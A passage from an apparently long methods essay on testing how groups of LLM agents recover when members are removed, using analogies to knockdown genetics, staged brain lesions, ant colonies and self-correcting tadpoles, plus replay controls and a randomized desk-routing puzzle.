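Some of these mismatches may instead occur because knockdown chemicals damage more than their target. The review *Genotype to Phenotype* describes work by Kok and colleagues, who made more than twenty zebrafish mutants. Ten lacked the expected defects, and only three had defects similar to those seen earlier in knockdown fish. Kok and colleagues suspected that side effects were more common than researchers had thought.

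Biologists can test for side effects by applying the knockdown to an animal that already has the mutation. Because the mutation has already disabled the target gene, any harm the knockdown adds should come from side effects. Sztal and colleagues found that the knockdown did not affect their mutant fish, which supports compensation. *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* used the same test on the fruit fly gene *pkm* and concluded that side effects, not missing compensation, might explain why knockdown flies stopped developing.

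A news group that starts without a checker resembles a knockout, because the coordinator can assign the checking to someone else from the beginning. A group that loses its checker midway has drafts waiting for approval and agents expecting replies. It might do worse for that reason, or better because the checker has already caught some errors. Experimenters studying how a running group recovers should therefore remove the agent midway through the run.

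They also have to decide what to do with the work the removed agent leaves behind. The review *Swimming Upstream to Understand Congenital Anomalies of the Kidney and Urinary Tract* points out that genetic instructions from the mother can persist in an early mutant embryo. Similarly, a removed checker's notes may stay in the shared files and help the other agents for hours.

The biologists' test for side effects also works for agents. An experimenter can apply the procedure for removing a checker to a group that never had one. If the group's score falls, the procedure itself is causing damage.

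### Controls for chance, disruption and warning

Luan and colleagues measured how much a group's results vary by chance by rerunning 536 failed runs of web tasks from the beginning, unchanged. Even with the models at their least random setting, the same failure occurred only 67.97% of the time. When they first replayed the recorded beginning of each run, this rose to 80.78%. An experimenter who studied only failed runs, or only successful ones, would therefore see many results change even if no agent had been removed.

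The remedy is to rerun the intact group from the moment of the removal as many times as the damaged one. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of how wording affects agents in a social-deduction game, uses this approach. The experimenters saved each of thirty games at the start of every game day. From each save, they ran two unaltered replays per player and compared them with replays in which the wording had been changed. Both kinds of replay shared every model reply up to the first change in wording, which reduced the noise.

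Repeated runs matter most for the small total loss in the invented example. With 100 independent jobs in each run, the gap of 0.05 between the intact and live groups has a standard error of about 0.047, so it could easily be chance. The 0.35 recovered by response has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is much less likely to be chance. A gap of 0.05 would be twice its standard error with about 350 jobs per run, although using the same jobs in every run may reduce that number.

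Stopping an agent can also disrupt a group in ways unrelated to the loss of its work. A *sham removal* measures this disruption by stopping the checker and immediately restarting it with its memory intact. If output dips as much as in a real removal, the interruption probably caused the dip.

Recovery may also depend on whether the other agents know about the loss. If the experimenter announces that the checker has been removed, the group doesn't have to detect it. A group that recovers only after an announcement can find a new route but may not notice that it needs one. A false announcement while the checker is still working shows whether the agents are reacting to the announcement or to missing approvals.

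Partial losses can be especially hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed messages between agents in 100 tasks. Among the 8,335 failures with full records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The figure was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, and zero when a message carrying evidence for a final decision did not arrive at all. Weakening an agent gradually may therefore change how visible the loss is as well as how large it is.

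### Cutting messages without removing anyone

Blocking an agent's messages while it keeps working can show whether the other agents depend on those messages. Zhou and colleagues ran the same interception software in their undisturbed runs but set it to leave messages unchanged, so the software itself could not have caused any difference between these runs and the blocked ones.

In this study, the arrangement of the group mattered far more than the choice of model. Flat groups succeeded in 53.0% of disturbed runs, compared with 3.3% for groups that worked in a line and 3.2% for groups under a supervisor. In the flat groups, the agent that gathered the evidence sent it both to a verifier and directly to the agent that made the final decision, so the evidence still reached the deciding agent if the message to the verifier was lost. This second route is parallel spare capacity, so flat groups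 should do about as well in a replay run as in a live one.

Other groups recovered by looking again. On one set of administrative tasks, the researchers blocked a tool's result partway through 110 runs in which the group had only one path for its evidence. The agents later received another table of results in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. The agents needed a fresh observation, but a group that routinely rechecks the page may make one without recognising that anything was missing.

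Blocking a message removes both its content and the event of receiving it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two by replaying recorded decisions in which the agent gets its partner's real message, a fixed dummy text in the same format, or nothing. If the dummy text works as well as the real message, the agent did not need the content.

Cutting messages can also leave the score unchanged because good and bad effects cancel out. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions separately and then froze those answers. Each agent could revise its answer after reading another agent's reasoning or, as a control, after thinking again with no message. On medical questions, when an agent running on Qwen3-4B was wrong and the other agent was right, it fixed its error 80.17% of the time with the message and 6.90% without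 it. When it was right and the other agent was wrong, it kept its correct answer 42.24% of the time with the message and 98.28% without it. Estimated overall accuracy was 70.89% with messages and 70.28% without, so an experimenter who saw only those two figures might think the agents had ignored one another.

### When the recording no longer fits

A replay becomes artificial as soon as the recorded agents would have said something different. For example, the writer's recorded message might be "I've corrected the sales figure you flagged," even though the experimenter has removed the checker and no one flagged a figure in the replay. To prevent this, SymTrace compares each new request with the recorded one and stops the replay if they don't match. Since most requests include earlier messages, the first mismatch may come soon after a removal.

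Ignoring the mismatch can make the recovery figure wrong, because the recording may contain help from the missing agent. In the invented example, the checker only approved or rejected drafts. Suppose it had also sent comments, and the writer had used them to correct 20 of the 50 drafts that succeeded in the replay. Those 20 drafts succeed because they already contain the corrections. If the writer had never received the comments, and nobody had responded to the loss, only 30 reports would have succeeded. Measured against that baseline, the group's response would have recovered 0.55, not 0.35.

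The direct loss therefore covers only what the agent contributed directly to the result. The figure for recovery by response is a net figure: what the other agents gained by responding, minus what they lost by no longer receiving the removed agent's help. Results from the replay control are clearest when the removed agent worked near the end of the route and few other agents had used its work.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that restarting a group from a recording gives a fair test only if the recording includes everything that affects what happens next, or if the experimenter can redraw any random parts. The recording must include memory contents, tool results and decisions about who acts next. If an agent keeps private notes that nobody recorded, or a website has changed since the intact run, the restarted group is no longer in the same situation. The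 same applies to the live run, which also starts from a restored state.

Shorter replays reduce these errors. Li and colleagues evaluate one revision at a time, always starting from the original answers, so one altered reply never feeds into the next. An experimenter could similarly restart the news agents from many points in the recording and compare only their first few decisions after each removal. This would show whether the agents begin to respond to the loss, but a new procedure that takes an hour to develop would appear only in the full live run.

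## What removing agents one after another can show

A replay control measures how much of a recovery depended on the other agents' reactions, but a standby, an attractor and adaptive rerouting can all produce the same scores. Comparing the removal of two agents at once with their removal one after the other adds information about timing, because the group can change between the losses only in the second case. If the extra time improves the result, something in the group must have changed after the first removal.

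### Together or in turn

The experimenter starts two copies of the same group. In the first copy, the experimenter removes the two agents, A and B, together. In the second, the experimenter removes A, waits, and then removes B. Both copies get the same time to settle before the experimenter measures the outcome, V.

Parallel copies and voters work the same way before and after a loss, so the result depends only on which agents are left:

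V(A then B) − V(A and B together) = 0.

Removing B before A should also make no difference.

If one group loses agent A and later agent B, the group that loses both together should lose them when the first group loses B. Otherwise one group will have done more jobs than the other by the time of the measurement. Another run that loses only A shows how far the first group had recovered when B left.

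Even when the difference is zero, the effect of losing two agents can differ from the sum of the effects of losing each alone. If two copies each succeed with probability 0.6 and one success is enough, losing either copy lowers the probability of success by 0.24, but losing both lowers it by 0.84. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, a simulation study of brain damage, treats a deficit that appears only after a certain combination of lesions as a hallmark of degeneracy. Such combinations can be disastrous even when the order and spacing of the losses don't matter.

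### A case for each mechanism

Suppose a group has five of these copies and the experimenter removes two. The other three succeed with probability 0.936, whether the two were removed together or a week apart.

Now suppose only A and B hold the group's source files. If either is removed, a fixed rule copies the other's files to a standby in ten minutes. Removing both at once leaves the group with no files, so it produces nothing. If B is removed an hour after A, the standby already has the files and completes 60% of the jobs.

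The 100 agents who follow the majority rule for names illustrate an attractor, again with replacements instead of removals. Replacing 60 agents at once with users of a rival name wipes out the old name, as before. If the experimenter replaces only 30, the old name falls to 70% but is back above 99% within four rounds. Replacing another 30 then lowers it to 70% again, and it recovers.

Finally, suppose the news agents lose their checker and their researcher. If the checker leaves first, the researcher and the coordinator devise a new check, and the coordinator learns from the researcher how to find figures in the sources. When the researcher leaves too, the coordinator can continue the work, and the group completes 80% of its reports accurately. If both leave at once, no remaining agent knows how to use the sources, and the group completes 30% of its reports accurately.

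| Mechanism | Outcome measured | Lost together | Lost in turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Success rate | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0 |
| Standby that copies files | Success rate | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attractor (replacements) | Share using the old name | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive rerouting | Success rate | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A positive difference therefore means that parallel copies can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that the agents rerouted, since the largest difference in the table comes from agents that never changed their rule.

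A difference of zero doesn't rule out rerouting either. If the coordinator could have learned to use the sources alone, both news groups would reach 80% given enough time to settle. The difference could even be negative, for example if the group handed A's work to B during the gap and stopped keeping notes that the others would need without B.

Experimenters also need to count runs, not just jobs. Most of a group's later jobs succeed if it finds a new procedure and fail if it doesn't, so twenty runs of a hundred jobs each are closer to twenty observations than to two thousand.

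### Changing the length of the gap

The three mechanisms that benefit from a gap between removals each depend on its length differently. In every run, the standby gets no benefit from a gap shorter than ten minutes and the full benefit from a longer one.

An attractor gives a gradual benefit. Suppose each removal leaves a backlog of 40 unfinished drafts, and the agents' habits clear half of any backlog each hour. Two removals together leave 80 drafts. With a gap of g hours, the backlog straight after the second removal is 40 + 40(0.5)^g, so the gap has saved

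40(1 − 0.5^g)

drafts, which is 20 after one hour, 30 after two and 35 after three. This advantage is temporary. After a three-hour gap and six more hours of settling, the two groups differ by about half a draft. An attractor produces a lasting difference only if the joint loss pushes the group out of its basin, as the 60 replacements did.

Rerouting can produce exactly the same average curve. If the agents try one new procedure an hour and each procedure has an even chance of working, the share of groups that have found one that works after g hours is 1 − 0.5^g. That is 50%, 75% and 88% after one, two and three hours, the same as the share of the backlog that the attractor clears. The two differ in individual runs. After an hour, every group with the queue habit has cleared about half of its backlog, whereas half of the searching groups have a working procedure and the rest have none.

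It may be better to measure the gap between removals in jobs than in hours, since agents with no work receive little evidence that anyone is missing. The experimenter can use this by giving the group a gap with no jobs. The file-copying rule would still finish on time, but the news agents would probably never notice that approvals had stopped.

### Wiping memory between removals

If the gap helps, the group must store the change somewhere. The language models' weights normally stay fixed during a run, so the change must be in the agents' memories, the shared files or the settings that control who receives what. Chen and colleagues, who built MeshHeal, mention two other systems that keep such records. AgentNet updates its routes from past interactions, and RAPS uses agents' reputations to isolate unreliable ones. Deleting the shared notes would leave both records in place.

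The experimenter can return each remaining agent's memory, and the group's shared records, to their state just before A's removal, then remove B while A stays out. If the benefit of the gap between removals disappears, it depended on something the group had recorded since losing A. This method is better than erasing everything, which would also make the agents forget the jobs they were doing and, in the groups that share a name, would erase the convention.

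This does not yet identify the mechanism, because the news agents would forget their new check, but the agents in the naming game would also lose their progress towards agreement, and the standby would lose its copied files. To narrow the question, the experimenter can delete only the messages and notes about the new procedure and keep the drafts, queues and copied files. If the score then falls from 80% to 30%, the group needed those messages and notes.

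Software also allows the reverse test, in which the experimenter gives those notes to a copy of the group that has never lost an agent, then removes both agents at once. If the copy scores 80% instead of 30%, the notes contain the new route. Either test needs a comparison group that undergoes the same deletion or receives notes of the same length about something irrelevant, in case the procedure itself changes the score.

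### Removing the same agent twice

Another way to look for learning is to put A back, let the group settle, and remove A again. If the first recovery takes T₁ hours and the second takes T₂, the saving is

1 − T₂/T₁.

If a group takes six hours to recover from the first removal and two hours to recover from the second, its recovery time has fallen by about 67%. A standby that takes over after a fixed time limit should be no faster the second time, and neither should a system returning to an attractor after two equal disturbances.

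Practice at the job could also shorten the second recovery. To check, the experimenter lets another copy of the group do the same number of jobs with A present, then removes A for the first time. If that group also recovers in two hours, the agents learned nothing useful from the earlier loss. Stored files can also shorten the second recovery, since a standby that kept its copies will start faster next time without having learned anything.

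Sometimes the second removal has no effect, because the agents kept using their new check after the checker returned. In that case, their rerouting has created spare capacity. Someone who saw only the second removal would correctly conclude that the group had a backup, but would not know that the agents had invented it after the first removal.

*ProtocolBench* (2025) compares communication protocols for groups of LLM agents and includes a test with repeated crashes. Recovery took about 8.0 seconds under every protocol when agents reconnected to the group's loop, and the slowest protocol added only 46 milliseconds. Such similar times suggest a fixed reconnection procedure. Comparing each group's later recoveries with its earlier ones would have provided better evidence. The test also mainly measured whether communication continued. Under the best protocol, the groups kept 98.85% of their earlier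 rate of finding answers, but that earlier rate was only 14.74%, even on a deliberately lenient measure.

### Brain operations in stages

Neuroscientists have compared removing brain tissue all at once with removing it in stages. In *A Search for the Spatial Engram Within the Frontal Lobes of Monkeys*, Butters, Pandya and colleagues (1972) trained ten monkeys to find food by alternating between a left and a right well, with five seconds between choices. They then removed the tissue lining the sulcus principalis, a groove in the frontal cortex, on both sides of the brain. Five monkeys lost it in one operation ten weeks after training. The other five had four operations three weeks apart, starting within a week of training, so both schedules ended at about the same time.

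The monkeys with staged operations made fewer total errors across three spatial tasks. On a new task, in which they had to remember for five seconds where the food was, all five reached the required standard, compared with three of the other five. The staged group did better even though repeated surgery had damaged the surrounding tissue and made its lesions larger.

The staged group's advantage on the alternation task took a long time to appear. One monkey in each group relearned the task within 1,000 trials. In the first 500 trials, the remaining monkeys averaged 193 errors in the staged group and 213 in the one-stage group, almost no difference. In the next 500, the averages were 124 and 191. Butters and colleagues suggest that staged lesions may not reorganise the brain by themselves, but may let an animal relearn faster with practice. A group of agents could behave the same way, so an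 experimenter who measured only the first few jobs after the second removal might miss the effect of the gap between removals.

The length of the gap between removals can matter too. According to *The Legacy of the Kennard Principle* (Elliott, 2020), Margaret Kennard reported in 1936 that monkeys recovered faster and more completely if she damaged the motor and premotor areas at different times. Adult monkeys with damage to both hemispheres kept some voluntary power if the operations were more than four weeks apart, but their recovery was minimal.

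A long gap between removals does not guarantee a strong recovery. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, two macaques received a second lesion, in the opposite hemisphere, about seven months after the first. Their performance dropped and had recovered only weakly up to twelve weeks later. The study can't show whether the gap helped, because it included no animals that lost both areas at once.

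Surgeons have also tested the same brain area twice in human patients. During operations on brain tumours called gliomas, they can briefly disable a small area with an electric current to see whether the patient needs it. The review *Neuroplasticity* describes repeat operations in which some areas that had been critical the first time no longer were. Patients with larger tumours showed less change between operations, perhaps because their brains had already compensated before the first one. An experimenter could similarly silence B for a few minutes before removing A and again after the group recovers. If the group depends on B more than before, or less, its route has probably changed.

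A simulation shows that gradual damage can be less harmful than sudden damage, even when the network doesn't search for alternatives. In *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery*, Saeedghalati and Abbassian (2015) built a three-layer network with 500 nodes per layer. A single learning rule adjusted its connections whenever the output was wrong. They removed neighbouring nodes from the middle layer, either all at once or one at a time, and counted the output errors. Errors peaked at a lower level when the nodes were removed one at a time.

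In one version, the network learned more slowly the more errors it made, and beyond a critical number of errors it almost stopped learning. Removing 30 nodes at once pushed the network past that number, and it did not recover. When the researchers removed the same 30 nodes at intervals of 30 time steps, the network stayed below the critical number and recovered. Its connections changed, so it processed its input in a new way, but it followed the same learning rule throughout. Time between removals can therefore have a lasting benefit without anything like agents discussing what to do next.

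### Ant colonies that lost their busiest workers

Ant colonies are closer to groups of agents, since researchers can remove whole members. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, studied 20 colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, with 1,307 workers in all. They painted each ant with a unique colour code. They filmed the colonies for five minutes on each of three days before the removals, and in the same way one and two weeks afterwards. On average, the ants spent 61% of their time immobile.

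The researchers removed the most active 20% of workers from five colonies, the least active 20% from nine, and a random 20% from six. The most active ants had spent 42% of their time on tasks, compared with 18% for their colonies as a whole, so the remaining ants must have averaged about 12%. If those ants had carried on as before, the colony average would have dropped to about 12%, which gives the same kind of baseline as a replay run.

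Within a week, the colonies' activity was not significantly different from its earlier level. Two weeks after the removal, most of the most active ants had previously been idle or wandering around the nest. With only five colonies, a small lasting loss of activity could have gone unnoticed, but the change in which ants were working is good evidence that the idle ants had been a reserve.

When colonies lost their most inactive workers, other workers did not become inactive in their place. Inactivity fell and was still low two weeks later, which counts against the idea that activity levels drift back to normal after any disturbance. Colonies seem to refill jobs such as foraging and brood care, but not their reserve of inactive workers. They kept working but had less cover against another loss, like a power network that has lost a redundant line.

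A fixed rule could explain all this. Each ant would start work when the need for it passed that ant's own threshold, so ants with high thresholds would stay idle until the busier ants disappeared and the need grew. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2016) simulated such colonies in *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies*. Colonies with varied thresholds lasted longer than those whose workers all had the same threshold, because idle workers replaced active ones. Charbonneau and colleagues consider thresholds one of several possible mechanisms.

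Bumble bees cover losses differently. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* reports that when researchers removed the most active bees before the colony needed more defence or temperature control, the remaining active bees worked harder and the idle ones did not step in. Both kinds of colony might keep up after one removal, but the bumble bees would be relying on fewer and busier workers.

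Charbonneau and colleagues removed workers from each colony only once, so they did not test the order or spacing of removals. A natural next experiment would identify the busiest and idlest fifths of each colony at the start, then remove both groups, either together or one after the other. If the ants only follow fixed thresholds, colonies should end up equally active in every case, because the same ants remain.

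### From animals to software agents

Butters and colleagues could not operate on the same monkey both in one stage and in four, so they compared different animals, and their two groups ended up with different amounts of damage. With software, the experimenter can save a group's state and start every condition from it: removing agents A and B together, A then B, and B then A. Stopping an agent also doesn't damage its neighbours the way repeated surgery did, though it may still interrupt their work.

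Fifty runs from one saved group provide a good estimate of what that group does, but little evidence about groups with different models, prompts or histories. Ten monkeys are a small sample, but they are at least separate animals. An experimenter who wants a general conclusion needs many separately built groups, as well as many runs of each. Resetting also has limits when the agents use outside services, because restoring an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

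The timescales for brains do not apply to groups of agents. A three-week gap may give nerve cells time to form new connections, whereas agents with fixed weights could share everything useful about a loss in a few messages, or learn nothing in a month. Because the weights are fixed, anything the agents learn during the gap has to be in records that an experimenter can inspect, copy or delete, which was impossible with the monkeys.

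### How performance declines as removals add up

The experimenter can remove more than two agents, one at a time, letting the group settle after each removal and plotting its score against the number removed. If the agents are independent copies and only one needs to succeed, the curve falls slowly at first and then steeply. If the job needs a minimum number of agents, the curve is a step. For example, a group of five that needs any three keeps its full score after two removals and drops to zero after the third.

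An attractor can also produce a step. Suppose 90 of 100 agents follow the majority rule, the other ten stubbornly use the rival name, and the experimenter removes ordinary agents one at a time. Each removal increases the stubborn agents' share of the group, and the old name can't persist once that share exceeds one ninth. The expected share of agents using the old name falls from 83% to 81% after five removals and 75% after ten. After the eleventh, the rival name takes over. In a real group, chance would probably cause the switch a little earlier.

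That limit is the same if the eleven agents are removed together, because ten stubborn agents still remain among 89 and the old name still disappears. These removals change the attractor, whereas the 60 replacements only moved the group away from it. The collapse starts so slowly that, by the expected shares, the old name takes more than thirty rounds to fall below half. An experimenter who allowed ten rounds for settling would therefore wrongly record another recovery.

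When a group reroutes, its score should dip after each removal and recover as the group finds a different route, until the remaining agents have no workable route left. A plot of only the settled scores also looks like a step. For example, three remaining news agents might still find new ways to check reports, but losing one more could make any independent check impossible. Their curve would then match that of the group that needed any three of its five members.

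After a sudden fall in performance, further removals may do little more damage. When Saeedghalati and Abbassian removed 80 neighbouring nodes one by one, the network withstood the first losses, and then its errors jumped. Removals from about the thirtieth onwards changed little, and the network began to recover once they stopped. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* also found a limit beyond which its simulated system could not overcome the damage, because recovery depended on the resources still available.

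Removing agents at two different speeds can separate some of the curves that look alike. Groups that rely on parallel copies should fail after the same number of losses at either speed. Groups that need time to find new routes should survive more losses when the removals are slower, but so should groups whose standbys need time to copy files. To tell the last two apart, the experimenter has to examine the route the work takes after each recovery. Standbys will have repeated the same takeover each time, while agents that reroute will have found different ways to do the work.

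## What novel and targeted removals can show

A group could recover from any number of removals by following a list of fallbacks, if its designer had foreseen each removal. To test whether the agents can do more than follow the list, an experimenter has to cause a loss that isn't on it. This is a *novel removal*, for which the group has no prepared fallback and no relevant training or earlier experience. In a *targeted removal*, the experimenter removes a specific part of the group, such as its coordinator, because only some explanations of a recovery depend on that part.

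A group with a fixed set of responses tries to match each loss to one of them. For example, if the checker goes silent, the researcher recalculates the figures, and if the publisher goes silent, the coordinator posts the reports. When none matches, the group does nothing or uses a response meant for a different problem. A group that searches for a response needs only a way to come up with options and a way to tell whether one has worked, so it can recover from a loss that nobody listed, as long as some route exists and the agents find it in time.

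### A publishing system with arbitrary rules

A language model has probably read about groups losing a member such as a checker, so the experimenter can build a workplace whose rules no text describes.

Suppose the news agents work in an invented publishing system. Only the checker may use the command that releases an accurate draft in one step. The system also contains six automatic desks with meaningless names such as Vell and Orm. Every agent can send drafts to the desks, but none has been told what the desks do. If a draft goes through the right sequence of three desks, they compare its figures with the sources and release it if it is accurate. A wrong desk sends the draft straight back. A program draws the sequence at random for each run, and a desk can appear more than once, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sequences.

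The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the intact group many times and confirm from the records that it uses the checker's command and never the desks. Search the agents' instructions and notes for any mention of the right order.
2. Have a program try all 216 orders without the checker, to confirm that a route exists and that the remaining agents have permission to use it.
3. Remove the checker midway through a run and allow the group 20 attempts at using the desks. A replay of the same removal should release no further drafts, which confirms that the usual route is closed.
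4. Trace how each released draft got through, and compare the share of groups that found the order with the share that would find it by random exploration.

An agent that picks desks at random and forgets the results has a 1 in 216 chance on each attempt. Over 20 attempts, its chance of success is

1 − (215/216)^20 = 0.089.

An agent that remembers which desks sent the draft back can work out one position at a time. At worst, it fails five times at each of the three positions and succeeds on its sixteenth attempt. With a limit of 20 attempts, an agent with perfect memory always succeeds, while one that explores at random nearly always fails.

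If the experimenter runs 20 groups, random exploration would find the route in about two of them. Fourteen successes would be overwhelming evidence that the agents do better than random, but four would not, because random exploration does at least that well about one time in ten. However, language models don't choose at random, and may favour the first desk on the list. For a more careful baseline, the experimenter can show the same agents replies from a system with a different order, and count how often their attempts happen to match the real order.

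The records should also cover what happens after the first success, because a group that has learned the route will send later drafts straight through it, while one that used it by chance without noticing will keep guessing.

Spare capacity and fixed habits can't release the drafts here. No other agent has the checker's command, and the designer prepared no standby. The queue habit would make the coordinator spend more time on the growing pile of drafts without releasing any. But a short program that tried each desk in turn and recorded the results would succeed. The test can therefore distinguish search from prepared responses, but not reasoning from a simple search rule.

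### How new is new to a language model?

The order of the desks can't have been in any model's training data, because a program generated it for that run. The method the agents used to find it is probably not new to them, though, since their training data certainly included descriptions of trying options in turn and taking notes, and developers may also have trained the models on similar puzzles.

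This objection is serious only if recovery must use nothing learned from past experience, a standard no person could meet either. An engineer who repairs an unfamiliar machine uses methods learned on other machines. A claim about the group depends on nobody having already connected this loss with this route.

The experimenter can still measure how much the agents rely on familiar material by comparing two versions of the system. In one, the desks have names such as "fact check" and "legal review", and the right order is the one a newsroom would use. In the other, the rules have the same structure but the names mean nothing. A group that finds the route only when the names make sense is applying what it knows about newsrooms. Agents that kept notes on one such puzzle have relevant experience for the next, so each run needs a fresh copy of the group.

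### Good scores in an unfamiliar field

A good score in unfamiliar conditions can hide that the agents have stopped working together. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied groups whose roles and message channels had been fitted automatically to one kind of question. They used two fitting methods, AgentDropout, the pruning method from the research on surplus members, and AFlow, which builds a workflow step by step. The study covered six kinds of question, ranging from legal rulings to university science. After fitting a group to one kind, the researchers froze its arrangement and tested it on the other five. They did not remove any agents, so only the kind of question was new.

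Some groups failed almost completely. An AgentDropout group fitted to true-or-false questions scored 72.5% on those and 0.1% on science, because it could not produce valid answers in other formats. Other groups seemed to adapt well. One fitted to legal questions scored 41.8% on science, compared with 38.9% for a group fitted to science. But when So and colleagues read the records, they found an agent assigned to extract legal text attempting a physics calculation. In another case, an agent that was supposed to validate an answer ignored it and solved the problem again. They call this "illusory coordination", because the individual models were strong enough to answer correctly even though the collaboration had broken down.

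They measured the breakdown in two ways. An agent's *role alignment* is

R = S₁ × (1 − S₂),

where S₁ is the similarity between its output and its role description, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and those of the other agents. An agent with S₁ = 0.6 and S₂ = 0.5 scores 0.3. *Connection significance* gives each incoming message a weight according to how closely the agent's output resembles it. The weight counts as positive if a language model judges the message useful and as negative if not. When the legal group moved to science, its role alignment fell to 22% of its former value and its connection significance went from positive to strongly negative. Across the six kinds of question, neither measure had a correlation with accuracy larger than 0.13 in either direction.

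Low role alignment does not always indicate a breakdown. An agent whose job is to extract legal text has to abandon that job to answer a physics question, which lowers its score. After a removal, the same departure from a role could be the start of a new route. Resemblance between a message and an output does not prove that the agent used the message. The second measure also varied with the model. Groups fitted to questions that combine several documents scored positive in all six fields on GPT-oss-20B and negative in all six on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

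The researchers' swapping experiment gives more direct evidence. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.24 percentage points when they kept a group's roles but gave it message channels fitted to other fields, compared with 13.00 points when they kept the channels and swapped the roles. Who sent messages to whom mattered little for most questions, but swapping the channels lowered accuracy by 5.36 points on questions that combine several documents.

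A removal experiment therefore needs to compare the group with one agent working alone. If a lone researcher finds the order of the desks as often as four agents together do, the recovery reveals little about the group. The experimenter can also make cooperation necessary by giving the coordinator, researcher and writer access to two desks each. If the right order includes desks assigned to different agents, those agents have to pass one another the draft and the results of earlier attempts, and the trace will record whether they did.

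### Surviving a new loss by luck

A group whose members have partly overlapping abilities can survive an unexpected loss without searching for a solution. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) compared overlapping parts with identical ones in a simulation of genes and proteins. Systems with overlapping parts kept working under more combinations of deleted genes, and their advantage grew with system size. A large system offers an enormous number of chains of reassignment like the one that let a spare searcher make up for a lost publisher.

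A group may survive removals partly by luck, depending on how its agents' skills overlap. Suppose a group needs a different agent for each of four jobs (searching, writing, checking and publishing) and has eight agents who can each do two of them. Compare two such groups. In the paired group, four agents can search or write, and four can check or publish. In the overlapping group, two can search or write, two can write or check, two can check or publish, and two can publish or search. Both groups have four agents able to do each job. There are 70 ways to remove four of the eight agents. The paired group can still fill every job after 36 of them, and the overlapping group after 66.

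The overlapping group would thus survive about 94% of these losses using only a rule that moves agents into unfilled jobs. Even ten recoveries from unplanned losses would be weak evidence against this explanation. The experimenter should calculate in advance which losses the group's existing abilities can cover, and focus on the rest. In the overlapping group, each of the four remaining cases leaves a job that no surviving agent can do. If the group recovers from one of these, some agent has found a way to do a job it couldn't do before.

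### When the puzzle is too hard

A group may be willing to look for another route and still fail to find one. Changing the number of desks on the unused route is a convenient way to adjust how hard it is to find.

| Desks on the route | Possible orders | Chance of finding it in 20 random attempts | Most attempts needed with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 97% | 6 |
| 2 | 36 | 43% | 11 |
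| 3 | 216 | 9% | 16 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 2% | 21 |

With one desk, success means almost nothing, because random exploration nearly always succeeds too. A much longer route would make luck negligible, but failure would then be almost uninformative because real agents lose track of their results over long routes.

The experimenter can check how hard the puzzle is by giving it to fresh copies of the agents as an ordinary task, with instructions explaining that the checker's command is unavailable and that another route exists. If the agents fail even then, their failure after a removal is uninformative. If they succeed here but fail after an unannounced removal, the obstacle is noticing the loss or realising that another route might exist.

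### Tadpoles with scrambled faces

Biologists have run an experiment of this kind on tadpoles, whose eyes, nostrils and jaws normally change position as they become frogs. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted a pump in the cell membranes of frog embryos, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. Some of the defects corrected themselves before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs.

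*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a later paper from the same research programme, calls the animals "Picasso tadpoles" and reports that they tended to become largely normal frogs because their organs moved along new, abnormal paths. It treats this as an example of what William James described as a fixed end reached by variable means. *Bioelectric networks* describes the organs as navigators that can get past obstacles where less competent ones would get stuck. According to *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, models in which cells only follow local rules do not capture this ability to reach the same anatomy by several paths.

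A new path does not by itself establish search, though. A marble released from a new spot in a bowl also takes a new path to the bottom, without searching for it. The tadpoles' organs may likewise be returning to a normal face from an unusually wide range of starting positions.

Later experiments found limits to the correction. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, caused four kinds of facial defects, three of which improved. Of the tadpoles exposed to the drug thioridazine, more than 60% had severely malformed facial cartilage at an early stage but only 13% did a few stages later. With another drug, ICI 118,551, 90 to 98% had severe defects at every stage, and some had cartilage missing altogether. The tadpoles corrected misplaced and misshapen parts but apparently could not make missing cartilage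 from scratch, which is a discouraging precedent for removal experiments.

In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed tadpoles to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The tadpoles' malformations persisted or grew worse, even though the affected structures were present. One measurement of the lower jaw worsened in every treated animal.

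These failures look like starting points outside a basin, but a search can also fail, and a drug can damage whatever carries it out. Pinet and colleagues cite an observation that facial cartilage becomes more uniform in untreated tadpoles too, so part of the correction may be a process that runs in every animal. But genes involved in remodelling tissue became more active in tadpoles that were correcting their faces, and Jones and colleagues found little of this activity after ivermectin. This suggests that some defects trigger an additional response, although that response could be prepared in advance.

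The dispute is partly about words. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a kind of attractor that exists far from equilibrium, so on that view the two are not rival explanations. The factual question is whether the tadpole's cells change how they respond when their usual response fails. These experiments altered the structures' starting positions and shapes, but did not block an organ that was already moving back. If an organ went around a barrier, search would become much more plausible. Until someone runs that test, a broad attractor with a few prepared responses explains the results at least as well as search does.

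### Choosing what to remove

Besides using novel removals, an experimenter can tell the mechanisms apart by removing a target that some of them depend on. The table gives the expected results for four targets. In the last two rows, the experimenter removes the target and then causes another loss, such as by removing the checker.

| Target | Parallel copies | Standby | Attractor | Adaptive rerouting |
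|---|---|---|---|---|
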